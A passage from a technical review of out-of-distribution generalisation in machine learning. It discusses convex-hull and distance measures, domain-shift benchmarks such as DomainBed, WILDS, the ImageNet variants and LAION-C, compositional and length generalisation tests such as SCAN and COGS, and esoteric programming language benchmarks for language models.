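In a reply titled *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) objected to measuring the hull in a layer's raw coordinates. Two units might respond to the angle of a line, one most strongly at 30 degrees and the other at 60. As the angle moves from 30 to 60, the first response falls while the second rises, and the pair of responses follows a curved path. If the training angles are 30 and 60 degrees, a test angle of 45 lies between them, but its pair of responses does not lie on the straight line between theirs. The test point is therefore inside the hull of the training angles but outside the hull of their responses.

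Bonnasse-Gahot looked for a simpler description with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer, here of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units. The inputs were the activities of the 128-unit last hidden layer in several networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Bonnasse-Gahot then fed the reconstructed activities back into the original network, without retraining it, to see whether it still classified correctly. Eight units in the narrow layer were enough to preserve its accuracy, and sometimes four were. In the compressed coordinates, almost all test points lay inside the training hull with 2, 4 or 8 dimensions, and about half did with 16.

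Such high coverage is unsurprising in so few dimensions. For an eight-dimensional normal distribution, the results of Hayakawa and colleagues imply that a little over 10,000 samples cover a typical new point with probability above 99.6%, and MNIST has 60,000 training images. The more informative finding is that the classifier needs only four to eight numbers from a layer of 128, which suggests that most of what makes the full hull hard to fill is irrelevant to the network's answer.

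In the 16-dimensional case, about half the test points fell inside the hull, so hull membership could be compared with nearness. Bonnasse-Gahot fitted a model that predicted whether the network would classify a test image correctly from whether the image was in the hull and how far it was from its nearest training point. The predictions depended mostly on distance. Hull membership helped slightly in some set-ups but not consistently, and points outside the hull but close to a training example tended to be classified well. The pattern was weaker for some distance measures in the fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, though these networks performed poorly.

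These test images came from the training distribution, so the experiment compares easy and hard in-distribution inputs. It does not show that distance would predict errors equally well on images from a different hospital or in a different drawing style.

### Interpolation along the data manifold

In the 2025 edition of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet argues that natural data lie on low-dimensional manifolds and that networks generalise by interpolating on "a learned approximation of the data manifold". A path of intermediate images gradually turns any handwritten digit into any other, and almost every image along the way looks like a digit. Averaging the pixels of two digits usually gives something that is not a digit, because the straight line between them leaves the manifold. If the training data lie on a circle, a new point on the circle between two training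 points is interpolation by Chollet's definition, but extrapolation by that of Balestriero and colleagues, because it falls outside the convex hull of the training data.

In Chollet's account, a network is a smooth function with enough parameters to memorise its training data. Training fits the function gradually, so at some stage before memorisation it roughly follows the manifold on which the data lie. The network can then generalise to a new input from the training inputs near it on the manifold. This works only if the training data cover the manifold densely, especially near the boundaries between classes. Chollet attributes this generalisation mostly to the structure of the data and much less to the network.

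In *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet describes what neural networks achieve as local generalisation. They cope with variations that appear extensively in training, such as camera angles or lighting in photographs of pets, but their answers soon stop making sense as inputs move away from those variations. Chollet contrasts this with extreme generalisation, the ability to handle a new situation with little or no data, which he attributes to abstraction and reasoning. A network learning to land a rocket on the moon from launch trials alone would need thousands or millions of them, whereas engineers can work out the launch from physics and need only a few attempts.

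These limits concern models that keep their weights fixed after training and apply what they have stored. According to Chollet, systems began in 2024 to search through possible solutions, or adjust their own weights, while working on a test problem. He credits o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI previewed that December, with the first signs of genuine fluid intelligence. In an invited talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) directs the criticism at large-scale pretraining, which he says has "plateaued on true generalization".

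The manifold account is hard to test unless someone specifies the manifold in advance. Otherwise its defenders can explain any success by saying that the input was near the manifold, and any failure by saying that it was not. Nearest-neighbour distance makes the account partly testable, but only once the researcher has chosen the coordinates.

An experiment in *Deep Learning with Python* shows how much that choice matters, although Chollet uses it to illustrate overfitting. He added 784 random values to each 784-pixel MNIST image in one copy of the dataset, and 784 zeros to each image in another. The network trained with the random values was only about one percentage point less accurate on held-out images than the one trained with zeros. The zeros leave d* unchanged, but the random values raise it by 784 and increase the distance between any two images, even nearly identical copies of the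 same digit. The random values therefore greatly change both the hull and the raw distance, although the network mostly learned to ignore them.

### Materials with an element missing from training

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, examined how often tests that look like extrapolation fall inside the region that a model's representation covers. They trained models to predict a material's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. For each test, they removed one group of materials from the training data and tested the model on that group. Each group consisted of all materials that contained a given element, contained any element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or had one of three kinds of structural symmetry. They used three databases of 76,000 to about a million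 materials and left out groups with fewer than 200 test materials, which gave more than 700 tasks.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, and negative for worse ones. On a random split of the Materials Project database, the graph neural network ALIGNN, which represents a crystal as a network of connected atoms, scored 0.996. XGBoost, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.979. When the test materials all contained an element that was absent from training, ALIGNN still scored above 0.95 on 85% of tasks and XGBoost on 68%. Tests on a withheld symmetry group were easier still, and ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on every space group, the finest division by symmetry. One reason is that a slight distortion can move a crystal into a different symmetry class, so removing all cubic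 crystals leaves many near-copies of them in the training data.

The failures were mostly with non-metals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. ALIGNN systematically overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions still had correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 with the true values, so it ranked the compounds better than its R² suggests. The number of training materials did not explain which elements the model failed on. An analysis of the errors suggested that the cause was chemical, because these elements affect the energy in ways the model could not learn from other elements.

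Accuracy on missing elements depended heavily on how the model encoded them. ALIGNN and the tree models describe an atom by properties such as its electronegativity and its row and column in the periodic table, so a missing element can lie between familiar ones. LLM-Prop, a language model that reads text descriptions of crystals, treats each element as a separate symbol. It had good ID accuracy but was the worst model on most missing-element tasks. A small dataset was enough for XGBoost to generalise well. With a dataset of about 1,200 materials made from only the six elements from chromium to copper, it scored between 0.87 and 0.93 whichever element was missing, compared with 0.93 on a random split.

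To explain the pattern, Li and colleagues distinguish two ways a material can be OOD. It is statistically OOD if some attribute has a different distribution from training, and representationally OOD if it lies outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's representation. They projected each representation onto a plane with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then estimated the density of training points around each test point and counted the test point as covered if the density exceeded a fixed threshold.

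| Test materials | Inside the covered region | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contain magnesium | 76% | much lower R² outside the region |
| Contain oxygen | 13% | R² above 0.9 inside, near 0 outside |
| Contain hydrogen | 13% | R² of 0.8 inside |
| Contain five or more elements | 92% | lower error than on the ID test |
| Contain any element from row 5 | 93% | good |

Li and colleagues argue that models trained on simpler materials succeeded on materials with five or more elements by interpolating, since most of these materials lay in the region covered by the training data. Other researchers had described this success as an ability that emerges in large deep-learning models.

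More training data reduced errors only on materials inside the region the training data covered. As the training set grew, errors on materials with five or more elements fell steadily, just as ID errors did, but errors on fluorine compounds rose. In the largest database, ALIGNN's average error on hydrogen compounds increased fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials, because the model increasingly overestimated their energies. The ID error alone would not have revealed these increases.

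Li and colleagues make a strong case that withholding a category does not by itself create a hard test, but their explanation of why is less secure. For ALIGNN, the covered region comes from a representation that the same network learned, so the region meant to explain the network's errors depends partly on the network itself. The row-5 result avoids this problem because it uses the tree models' fixed input descriptors. The projection onto two dimensions is also a concern. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight projection methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the hull of all the others, but the resulting plots wrongly suggested interpolation. They did not test UMAP, but it also reduces many dimensions to two. Li and colleagues acknowledge that density tracks errors only on average.

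### How the choice of representation changes the answer

The distributional definition of OOD does not depend on the encoding of the inputs, as long as it loses no information. If P and Q differ, they still differ after any one-to-one recoding, and an input outside the support of P remains outside it. Distance-based definitions do depend on the encoding. Stretching or rotating the input space does not change which points lie in the convex hull of the training data, but bending it can. Changing the units of one coordinate can change which training point is nearest.

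Suppose an encoding has one coordinate for each element, which records how much of that element a material contains. If no training material contains magnesium, the magnesium coordinate is always zero in training, and every magnesium compound lies outside the hull, however much data there is. If the encoding instead gives the row and column of each element in the periodic table, magnesium (row 3, column 2) is halfway between beryllium (row 2, column 2) and calcium (row 4, column 2), so it is inside the training range if both of those elements appear in training. Whether the same test data fall outside the training range therefore depends on the encoding, even though both encodings identify the element.

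A test can be OOD in the distributional sense regardless of the encoding, but whether it requires extrapolation depends on the representation and on how distance is measured in it. A researcher who wants to use distance to explain errors has to choose both before looking at the errors.

A network can mislabel an input that is close to the training data in its representation, because the representation may have discarded information that matters. Suppose a network for chest X-rays ignores a faint shadow that never appeared in training, and at a new hospital that shadow indicates disease. The network then represents ill patients' scans the same way as healthy ones, so the scans count as close to the training data but get the wrong label. Ignoring the pixel's colour in the earlier cat and dog photographs would be harmless, but it may be impossible to tell from the training data whether the discarded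 information matters.

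## Benchmarks built from shifted data

Researchers who build an OOD benchmark have to decide which differences between training and test data count as a shift. Most divide the data by source or style, for example by training on data from some hospitals and testing on data from others. The size of the shift then depends on how much the chosen sources or styles happen to differ.

### How to make one

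PACS, a widely used image dataset, contains seven classes, such as dogs and guitars, in four styles, or domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. To test generalisation to sketches, a researcher trains a network on the other three styles and measures its accuracy on the sketches. The researcher usually repeats this for each style and averages the four results, since one style may be unusually easy.

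The rules must also state what a developer may use before the test. Information about the test domain can come from unlabelled sketches, a few labelled sketches used to choose between trained networks, or a starting network already trained on other images.

The last choice is the metric. Besides average and worst-domain accuracy, some benchmarks use macro F1. This metric gives each class a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, then averages the scores so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

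### DomainBed and the choice of settings

Papers on domain generalisation used to differ in their datasets, networks and tuning, which made their scores hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to test all methods under the same conditions. Its first version had seven image datasets. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet vary picture style, VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita has wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in different places. Rotated MNIST rotates handwritten digits by different angles. In these six, a change of domain alters the images but probably not the correct label for a given image, so they mainly test covariate shift. In the seventh, Colored MNIST, the link between colour and label changes across domains.

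Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight specialised methods, including IRM and group DRO. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain, and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Their version of ERM beat the best published results they found on four standard datasets. On PACS, for instance, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They suspected the gains came from a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped or recoloured copies of the training images.

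Specialised methods might have gained from the same improvements, so the fairer comparison gives them to every method. ERM then averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets, and the best specialised method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. (CORAL trains the network to give its features the same mean and covariance in every domain.)

These averages depend on how the developer chooses the settings, such as the strength of IRM's penalty. A developer who has no data from the test domain can hold back part of each training domain and pick the network that scores best on the held-back data. The developer can also leave out each training domain in turn, measure accuracy on it, and then retrain on all of them with the best settings. DomainBed also reports an "oracle" result, which uses data from the test domain to choose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the oracle a valid way to benchmark a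 method, but it shows how much the choice of settings matters.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back part of each training domain | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test domain (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

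The Colored MNIST columns average over its three domains, each of which serves once as the test domain. IRM leads ERM by almost 12 points there when the settings are chosen with the oracle, but the lead disappears when they are chosen with held-back training data. In the usual version of the test, colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training domains. If a developer trains 20 networks and only one learns shape, that network will score lower on held-back training data than the ones that learned colour, and the developer will discard it. Holding back a whole training domain does not help, because colour also predicts the label better than shape in that domain.

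Choosing a method's settings therefore requires a separate assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

DomainBed's rules also allow some information about the test domain to leak into training. For PACS, every network started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. ERM scored 97.8% when photographs were the held-out style, against 88.1% for art paintings, 79.1% for sketches and 78.0% for cartoons. Photographs may be easier to classify anyway, but they were not a truly unseen domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubt that some of the tasks are realistic, since someone who needed to classify cartoons would probably collect and label a few.

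### Hospitals, cameras, texts and tables

*WILDS*, the collection of real-world shifts mentioned earlier, takes its domains from applications where developers face data from sources absent from the training data. In its Camelyon17 dataset, a network decides whether small patches of lymph-node tissue contain a tumour. The training data come from three hospitals, the data for choosing settings from a fourth, and the test data from a fifth. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how they stain and scan the tissue. ERM correctly classified 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% of patches from the fifth hospital.

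The task in the iWildCam dataset is to name the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera. The benchmark trains on 243 cameras and tests on 48 others. The background and lighting change from camera to camera, which is covariate shift. The mix of species also changes, which is label shift. The ERM baseline had a macro F1 of 47.0 on new photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on the new cameras. In 2022, Goyal and colleagues reached 46.0 on the new cameras by fine-tuning CLIP, a much larger model pretrained on captioned images from the web.

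The shift may explain only part of the gap between two such scores. The fifth hospital's slides might be harder to read even for a network trained on slides from that hospital. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to train a second network on data from the test domain and measure its score there.

Similar suites exist for text and tabular data. BOSS (Yuan and colleagues, 2023) covers five language tasks, such as sentiment analysis, each with one dataset for training and three from other sources for testing. The specialised methods they tried gave no significant improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, much as in DomainBed. TableShift (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023) has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as finance and health care. The loss of accuracy was strongly related to the change in label frequencies between training and test data.

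### The ImageNet family

In another group of benchmarks, the training set is always ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, and only the test set varies. Each test set differs from ImageNet in its own way.

ImageNet-C corrupts ImageNet's validation photographs with noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, or digital distortions such as heavy compression, each at five intensities. The object stays the same, so this is covariate shift by construction. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch replace photographs with renditions, such as paintings, sculptures and drawings. For a network trained on ImageNet, this is close to pure diversity shift, because the training set contains few such images.

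Other test sets consist of newly collected photographs. For ImageNetV2, researchers repeated ImageNet's collection procedure as closely as they could, so any shift comes from small differences in how they selected the images. ObjectNet shows household objects at unusual angles, such as a chair lying on its side, and in unusual places. The unusual places weaken the link between object and background, so the test includes some correlation shift. ImageNet-A contains photographs that its makers chose because an existing network misclassified them, so it is partly a test of difficulty.

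For several years, networks did far worse on most of these sets than on ImageNet. Then, in 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions from 400 million pairs collected on the web. It can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Its developers, Radford and colleagues, compared it with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, and both scored 76.2% on ImageNet itself.

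| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet (unusual angles and places) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 25.2% | 60.2% |

CLIP can classify drawings and ResNet-101 mostly cannot, but CLIP was trained on data from the web, which is full of captioned drawings. A test set is OOD only relative to a particular training set. ImageNet-Sketch is OOD for a network trained on ImageNet, but it may not be for one trained on the web.

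### Removing renditions from web data

In 2023, researchers retrained CLIP after removing training images that closely resembled the test images, and it still generalised well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) points out that this check is too narrow, because removing near-copies of a particular sketch of a dog leaves millions of other sketches in the training set. The paper estimates that at least 6.4% of the images left after the 2023 filtering were renditions, such as sketches.

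They therefore set out to remove the whole style. They started with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, which they reduced to 200 million by removing duplicates. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images, and 12,000 from the usual test sets, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image counted as natural if it preserved fine texture and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified. They trained classifiers on these labels and made them strict enough that 98% of the images accepted in validation were correct. This yielded 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, with all doubtful images left out. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained many images of the wrong kind.

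Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each, so that only the mix of images differed. The scores below are averages over the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

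Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated that the random sample contained between about 4.5 and 8 million renditions, along with many ambiguous images. Without these images, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million images as for 57 million. They expect the loss to persist in larger training sets, but could not test this because they had run out of cleanly sorted images.

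The model trained on natural images scored 17.8% on renditions, so it did learn something about them, since guessing would score below 1%. Models also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy when the renditions were added to a larger set of natural images. However, about 2% of the supposedly natural images were probably something else, so the 17.8% may slightly overstate what a network can learn from photographs alone.

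Given this result, CLIP's high scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch still show that it classifies drawings well, but they give a developer little reason to expect similar success on a kind of image that is missing from the web. When a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders cannot check which kinds of image are missing from it.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C has the same problem, since blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common online. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found LAION images that resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. On a simplified version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes, the models they tested had an average accuracy near or above 60% even at the highest intensities, and the best models no longer differed clearly in accuracy.

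Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions designed to be rare even on the web. It applies each distortion at five intensities to 273 photographs from each of 16 classes, giving about 131,000 test images. They tested 58 vision models and compared them with 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The table gives the accuracy of one large model, averaged over the five intensities, before and after fine-tuning on images with the same distortions. The last column compares the best model with the best person.

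| Distortion | Before | After | Best model against best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small pictures of similar colour replace each tile | 45.2% | 80.6% | similar |
| Vertical lines: bent line segments replace the image | 51.2% | 93.6% | similar |
| Glitched: strips of the image and its colours shift sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% | similar |
| Luminance checkerboard: squares become lighter or darker | 88.2% | 97.8% | model far ahead |
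| Geometric shapes: circles, stars and squares cover the object | 64.4% | 89.8% | model far ahead |
| Stickers: patches of other images cover the object | 24.6% | 67.4% | model far ahead |

The same model scored 99.8% on undistorted photographs, so the distortions greatly reduced its accuracy. The scores after fine-tuning show that most distorted images still contain enough information to identify the object. Those scores do not measure OOD ability, because by then the training data included the distortions.

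Li, Klein and colleagues cannot prove that nothing similar occurs in LAION, and their evidence is indirect. Models perform worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, and LAION-C is also further from LAION on a standard measure of the distance between image collections (about 70, against about 40 for ImageNet-C). Difficulty is weak evidence of novelty, because familiar kinds of image can also be hard to recognise. The distance is more direct evidence, although it relies on features from a CLIP model.

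The comparison with people also depends on how the test was built. The distortions were chosen partly because they were hard for models, and the top intensity was set so that either people or a particular model would do no better than chance. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people on each distortion probably favours the models somewhat. Even so, the result is a large change from a few years earlier, when people did much better than any model on distorted images.

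The models that reached these scores recognise images differently from people. Li, Klein and colleagues measured the overlap between the images that models and people got wrong, on a scale from 0 (no more overlap than chance) to 1 (exactly the same mistakes). The values ranged from 0 to 0.4. The researchers suspect that the models use many cues at once, including the background.

### Overall shape

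In September 2026, *iScience* published a study of object recognition by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu J. He and colleagues. dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that the study compared people with more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some were plain black silhouettes. Others showed a texture, such as fur, without an outline, or filled the picture with many small objects, which kept the details but removed the usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the overall shape could identify the object.

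In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, while most networks failed completely and gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail" for cats and butterflies. Models trained on both images and text were generally closer to people, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

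Both findings can hold because the tests leave different cues in the image. A photograph of a cat covered in stickers may still show patches of fur, the cat's colours and part of a sofa. A network that uses such fragments better than a person can in 2.5 seconds will outscore the person without recognising the cat's overall shape. A silhouette removes the fragments, and the crosses replace them with misleading ones. LAION-C's vertical lines destroy texture, and at their highest intensity people beat every model, which fits this explanation.

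The set of permitted answers also affects a model's score. LAION-C counts only a model's probabilities for its 16 classes, so a network that would otherwise classify a cat filled with crosses as chain mail cannot give that answer. It has to choose among classes such as cat, dog and chair, and might choose correctly from weak evidence of shape.

*Evaluating Model to Human Alignment Image Occlusion* (Tousi, Shayanfar and Mur, 2025) found that models trained on images and text beat people at recognising heavily covered objects, while most models trained on images alone became much worse. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another. People identified the object by its shape in 87% of trials, and five leading networks did so in 35%. Only the people were told to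 judge by shape, but the networks gave neither the shape nor the texture answer in 39% of trials, so the missing instruction cannot explain the whole difference.

A network can be worse than people at recognising objects by shape and still make some use of shape. The 2018 paper *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* concluded that the networks of the time used local pieces of an outline but did not represent the whole shape. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes tests in which more recent systems recognised an outline of a banana and a silhouette of a bear, though two easy pictures are little evidence of how the systems would do on harder ones.

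Which result matters to a developer depends on which cues the new conditions will remove. Fog and dusk hide texture and leave a rough silhouette, so in those conditions a driving system may show the weakness that Kato, He and colleagues found, even if it does better than people on partly hidden objects in clear daylight.

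## Benchmarks of new combinations, longer problems and unfamiliar tasks

In language, programming and mathematics, a test example can be new even when all its parts are familiar, because it combines them in a new way or contains more of them. Success on new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalisation, and success on examples longer than any in training is called length generalisation.

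In both cases the test distribution Q extends outside the support of P, though its marginals may stay within the support of P's marginals. Suppose the training data contain "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" but never "jump twice". Both words are familiar, but P gives the phrase no probability, so the data are consistent with "jump twice" meaning "jump five times". The designer of such a benchmark assumes a rule, here that "twice" affects jumping as it affects walking, and tests whether the network follows it.

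### SCAN and COGS

SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, pairs about 20,000 commands in simplified English with the actions they describe. The command "jump around left after walk twice" works out as follows:

1. "After" reverses the order, so "walk twice" comes first and gives WALK WALK.
2. "Jump left" on its own would be LTURN JUMP, a left turn and then a jump.
3. "Around" repeats that pair four times to complete a circle, giving LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

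The correct output is these ten actions in order, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

| Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" inside longer commands, after training on it only by itself | 90.3% |
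| "Jump" inside longer commands, after training on it only by itself | 1.2% |

"Turn left" was much easier than "jump" because the networks had been trained to produce LTURN within a sequence, for commands such as "walk left", but to produce JUMP only as a complete answer.

In COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. In some tests, a noun that was always the subject of a sentence in training becomes the object. In others, phrases are nested more deeply than in training. Networks scored 96–99% on new sentences from the training distribution and 16–35% on the new combinations.

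### Better architectures, prompts and position codes

Some of these failures came from ordinary details of training. In 2021, Csordás and colleagues raised the COGS score of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, from 35% to 81%. Their changes included encoding word positions differently and training for longer. Earlier researchers had stopped training when ID accuracy levelled off, although OOD accuracy was still rising.

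Failures on new combinations proved easier to fix than failures on longer problems. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a series of small problems in which word meanings kept changing, so it had to infer them from a few examples. Its error rate fell below 1% on SCAN's new-word tests, but it failed completely on SCAN's length test and on the deeper nesting in COGS.

Prompting did help with longer problems. Zhou and colleagues (2022) had a version of GPT-3 split each SCAN command into short phrases, translate the shortest first and reuse the results. With 14 worked examples, it scored at least 99% on every SCAN test, including the one for length, compared with 16% for an ordinary prompt that asked for intermediate steps. But SCAN had been public for four years by then, so it may have been in the model's training data.

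McLeish and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits, giving each digit a code for its place within its number. The transformers then added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. The code supplies part of the rule for addition, which treats every column alike.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on chains of up to 128 logical steps, each of the form "A is true, and if A then B, so B is true". The symbols were random, so the models could not rely on facts learned in training. Most models solved the longest chains, and the study concludes that length alone does not cause early failure. But nobody outside the companies that trained these models knows how long the chains in their training data were, so the 128-step chains may not be longer than those in training.

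### Chain-of-thought under controlled shifts

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, examine why this might help with longer problems. If the final answer is wrong, some step was the first to go wrong, and the model took that step from a correct starting point. The probability of a wrong answer is therefore at most the sum of the steps' error rates, measured from correct starting points. With nine steps and a 1% error rate at each, that probability is at most 9%. Liang and colleagues prove a version of this bound for the losses used to train language models.

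They tested the idea with chains of five operations on strings of Greek letters. For example, reversing αβγ gives γβα, and duplicating each letter then gives γγββαα. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small pretrained language model, on short chains and tested it on longer ones.

| Chains in fine-tuning | Steps written out: 3-step test | Steps written out: 9-step test | Answer only: 3-step test | Answer only: 9-step test |
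|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 91.8% | 22.3% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| 3 steps | 99.3% | 79.3% | 75.9% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 steps | 100.0% | 90.4% | 51.0% | 5.7% |

Writing out the steps helped greatly, but errors grew faster than simple accumulation would predict. If the model in the first row made independent errors at a constant rate, 91.8% on three steps would imply about 77% on nine, but it scored 22.3%. This is probably because the steps themselves had become unfamiliar. At each step the model reads a list of the remaining operations, and a model fine-tuned on single steps was never trained on a list of nine. The simple bound still holds, but it requires the error rates on these longer lists, which training on single steps does not measure. Liang and colleagues add a term to their bound for such a mismatch.

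They also tested new combinations by leaving one operation out of all the multi-step training chains while keeping it in the single-step ones. Accuracy on nine-step chains was between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. Average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85.4% to 67.6% when the steps no longer repeated the current string and the remaining operations in full.

For a more realistic test, Liang and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They fine-tuned two other small models on 30,000 problems from a larger collection, MetaMathQA. They chose these problems either at random or to differ from GSM8K in one respect.

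| Fine-tuning problems | Llama2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 64.4% |
| Random selection | 39.1% | 79.2% |
| Different topics | 37.5% | 78.6% |
| Different numbers of steps | 36.6% | 79.5% |
| Answers of different sizes | 38.7% | 79.1% |

None of the shifts lowered the score by more than 2.6 points, but the shifts were mild. MetaMathQA consists largely of reworded problems from GSM8K's training set and one other collection, and Liang and colleagues describe the change as a shift within one family of data. Qwen2.5-3B solved most of the test problems before fine-tuning, so much of its skill came from data that the experiment did not control. These models are also far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and Llama 2 dates from 2023.

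### Original problems and esoteric programming languages

Companies rarely publish the data they train large language models on, so benchmark designers need indirect ways to make their tests unfamiliar, such as writing new problems. *GENERAL365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) collects 365 original problems that need only school-level knowledge and that a web search does not find, and adds 1,095 variants. One problem gives fifteen facts about five people's ages, clothes and home regions and asks for every possible age of one of them. The best of 26 models, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 62.8%. This score doesn't measure the effect of novelty, because Liu and colleagues had removed the problems that leading models solved easily.

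*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) tests whether models can solve ordinary programming problems in five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as jokes or puzzles. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a tape of memory cells and change them, Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. All five languages can express any program that Python can, but Sharma and Chopra found only between 11 and 2,028 public GitHub repositories for each, against 684,596 for Python. They also argue that companies have no commercial reason to train models on these languages.

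The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the highest score for any model, language and prompting method was 11.2%, and no model solved a problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels. Including three worked examples in the prompt raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) reported a larger gain with Pyth, where examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to Pyth's close relation to Python.

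The *EsoLang-Bench* website presented the low scores as evidence that models rely on memorised training data rather than "genuine programming reasoning". It also reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 13.8% on Brainfuck when it could run its programs.

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported different results. It tested six agents on the same problems in four of the languages. Each agent could edit files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem.

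| | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Public repositories* | *125* | *11* | *86* | *2,028* | |
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% | 24.7% |
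| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 had solved at most 6.2% of the Brainfuck problems in the original study, so those scores did not show a fixed limit of the model. The results in the table also weaken the case that rarer languages are harder for models. Brainfuck is by far the most common of these languages on GitHub, but Sonnet solved 15% of the problems in it and 100% in Whitespace. Esoteric languages are designed to be awkward to program in, and a low score may reflect that as much as unfamiliarity.

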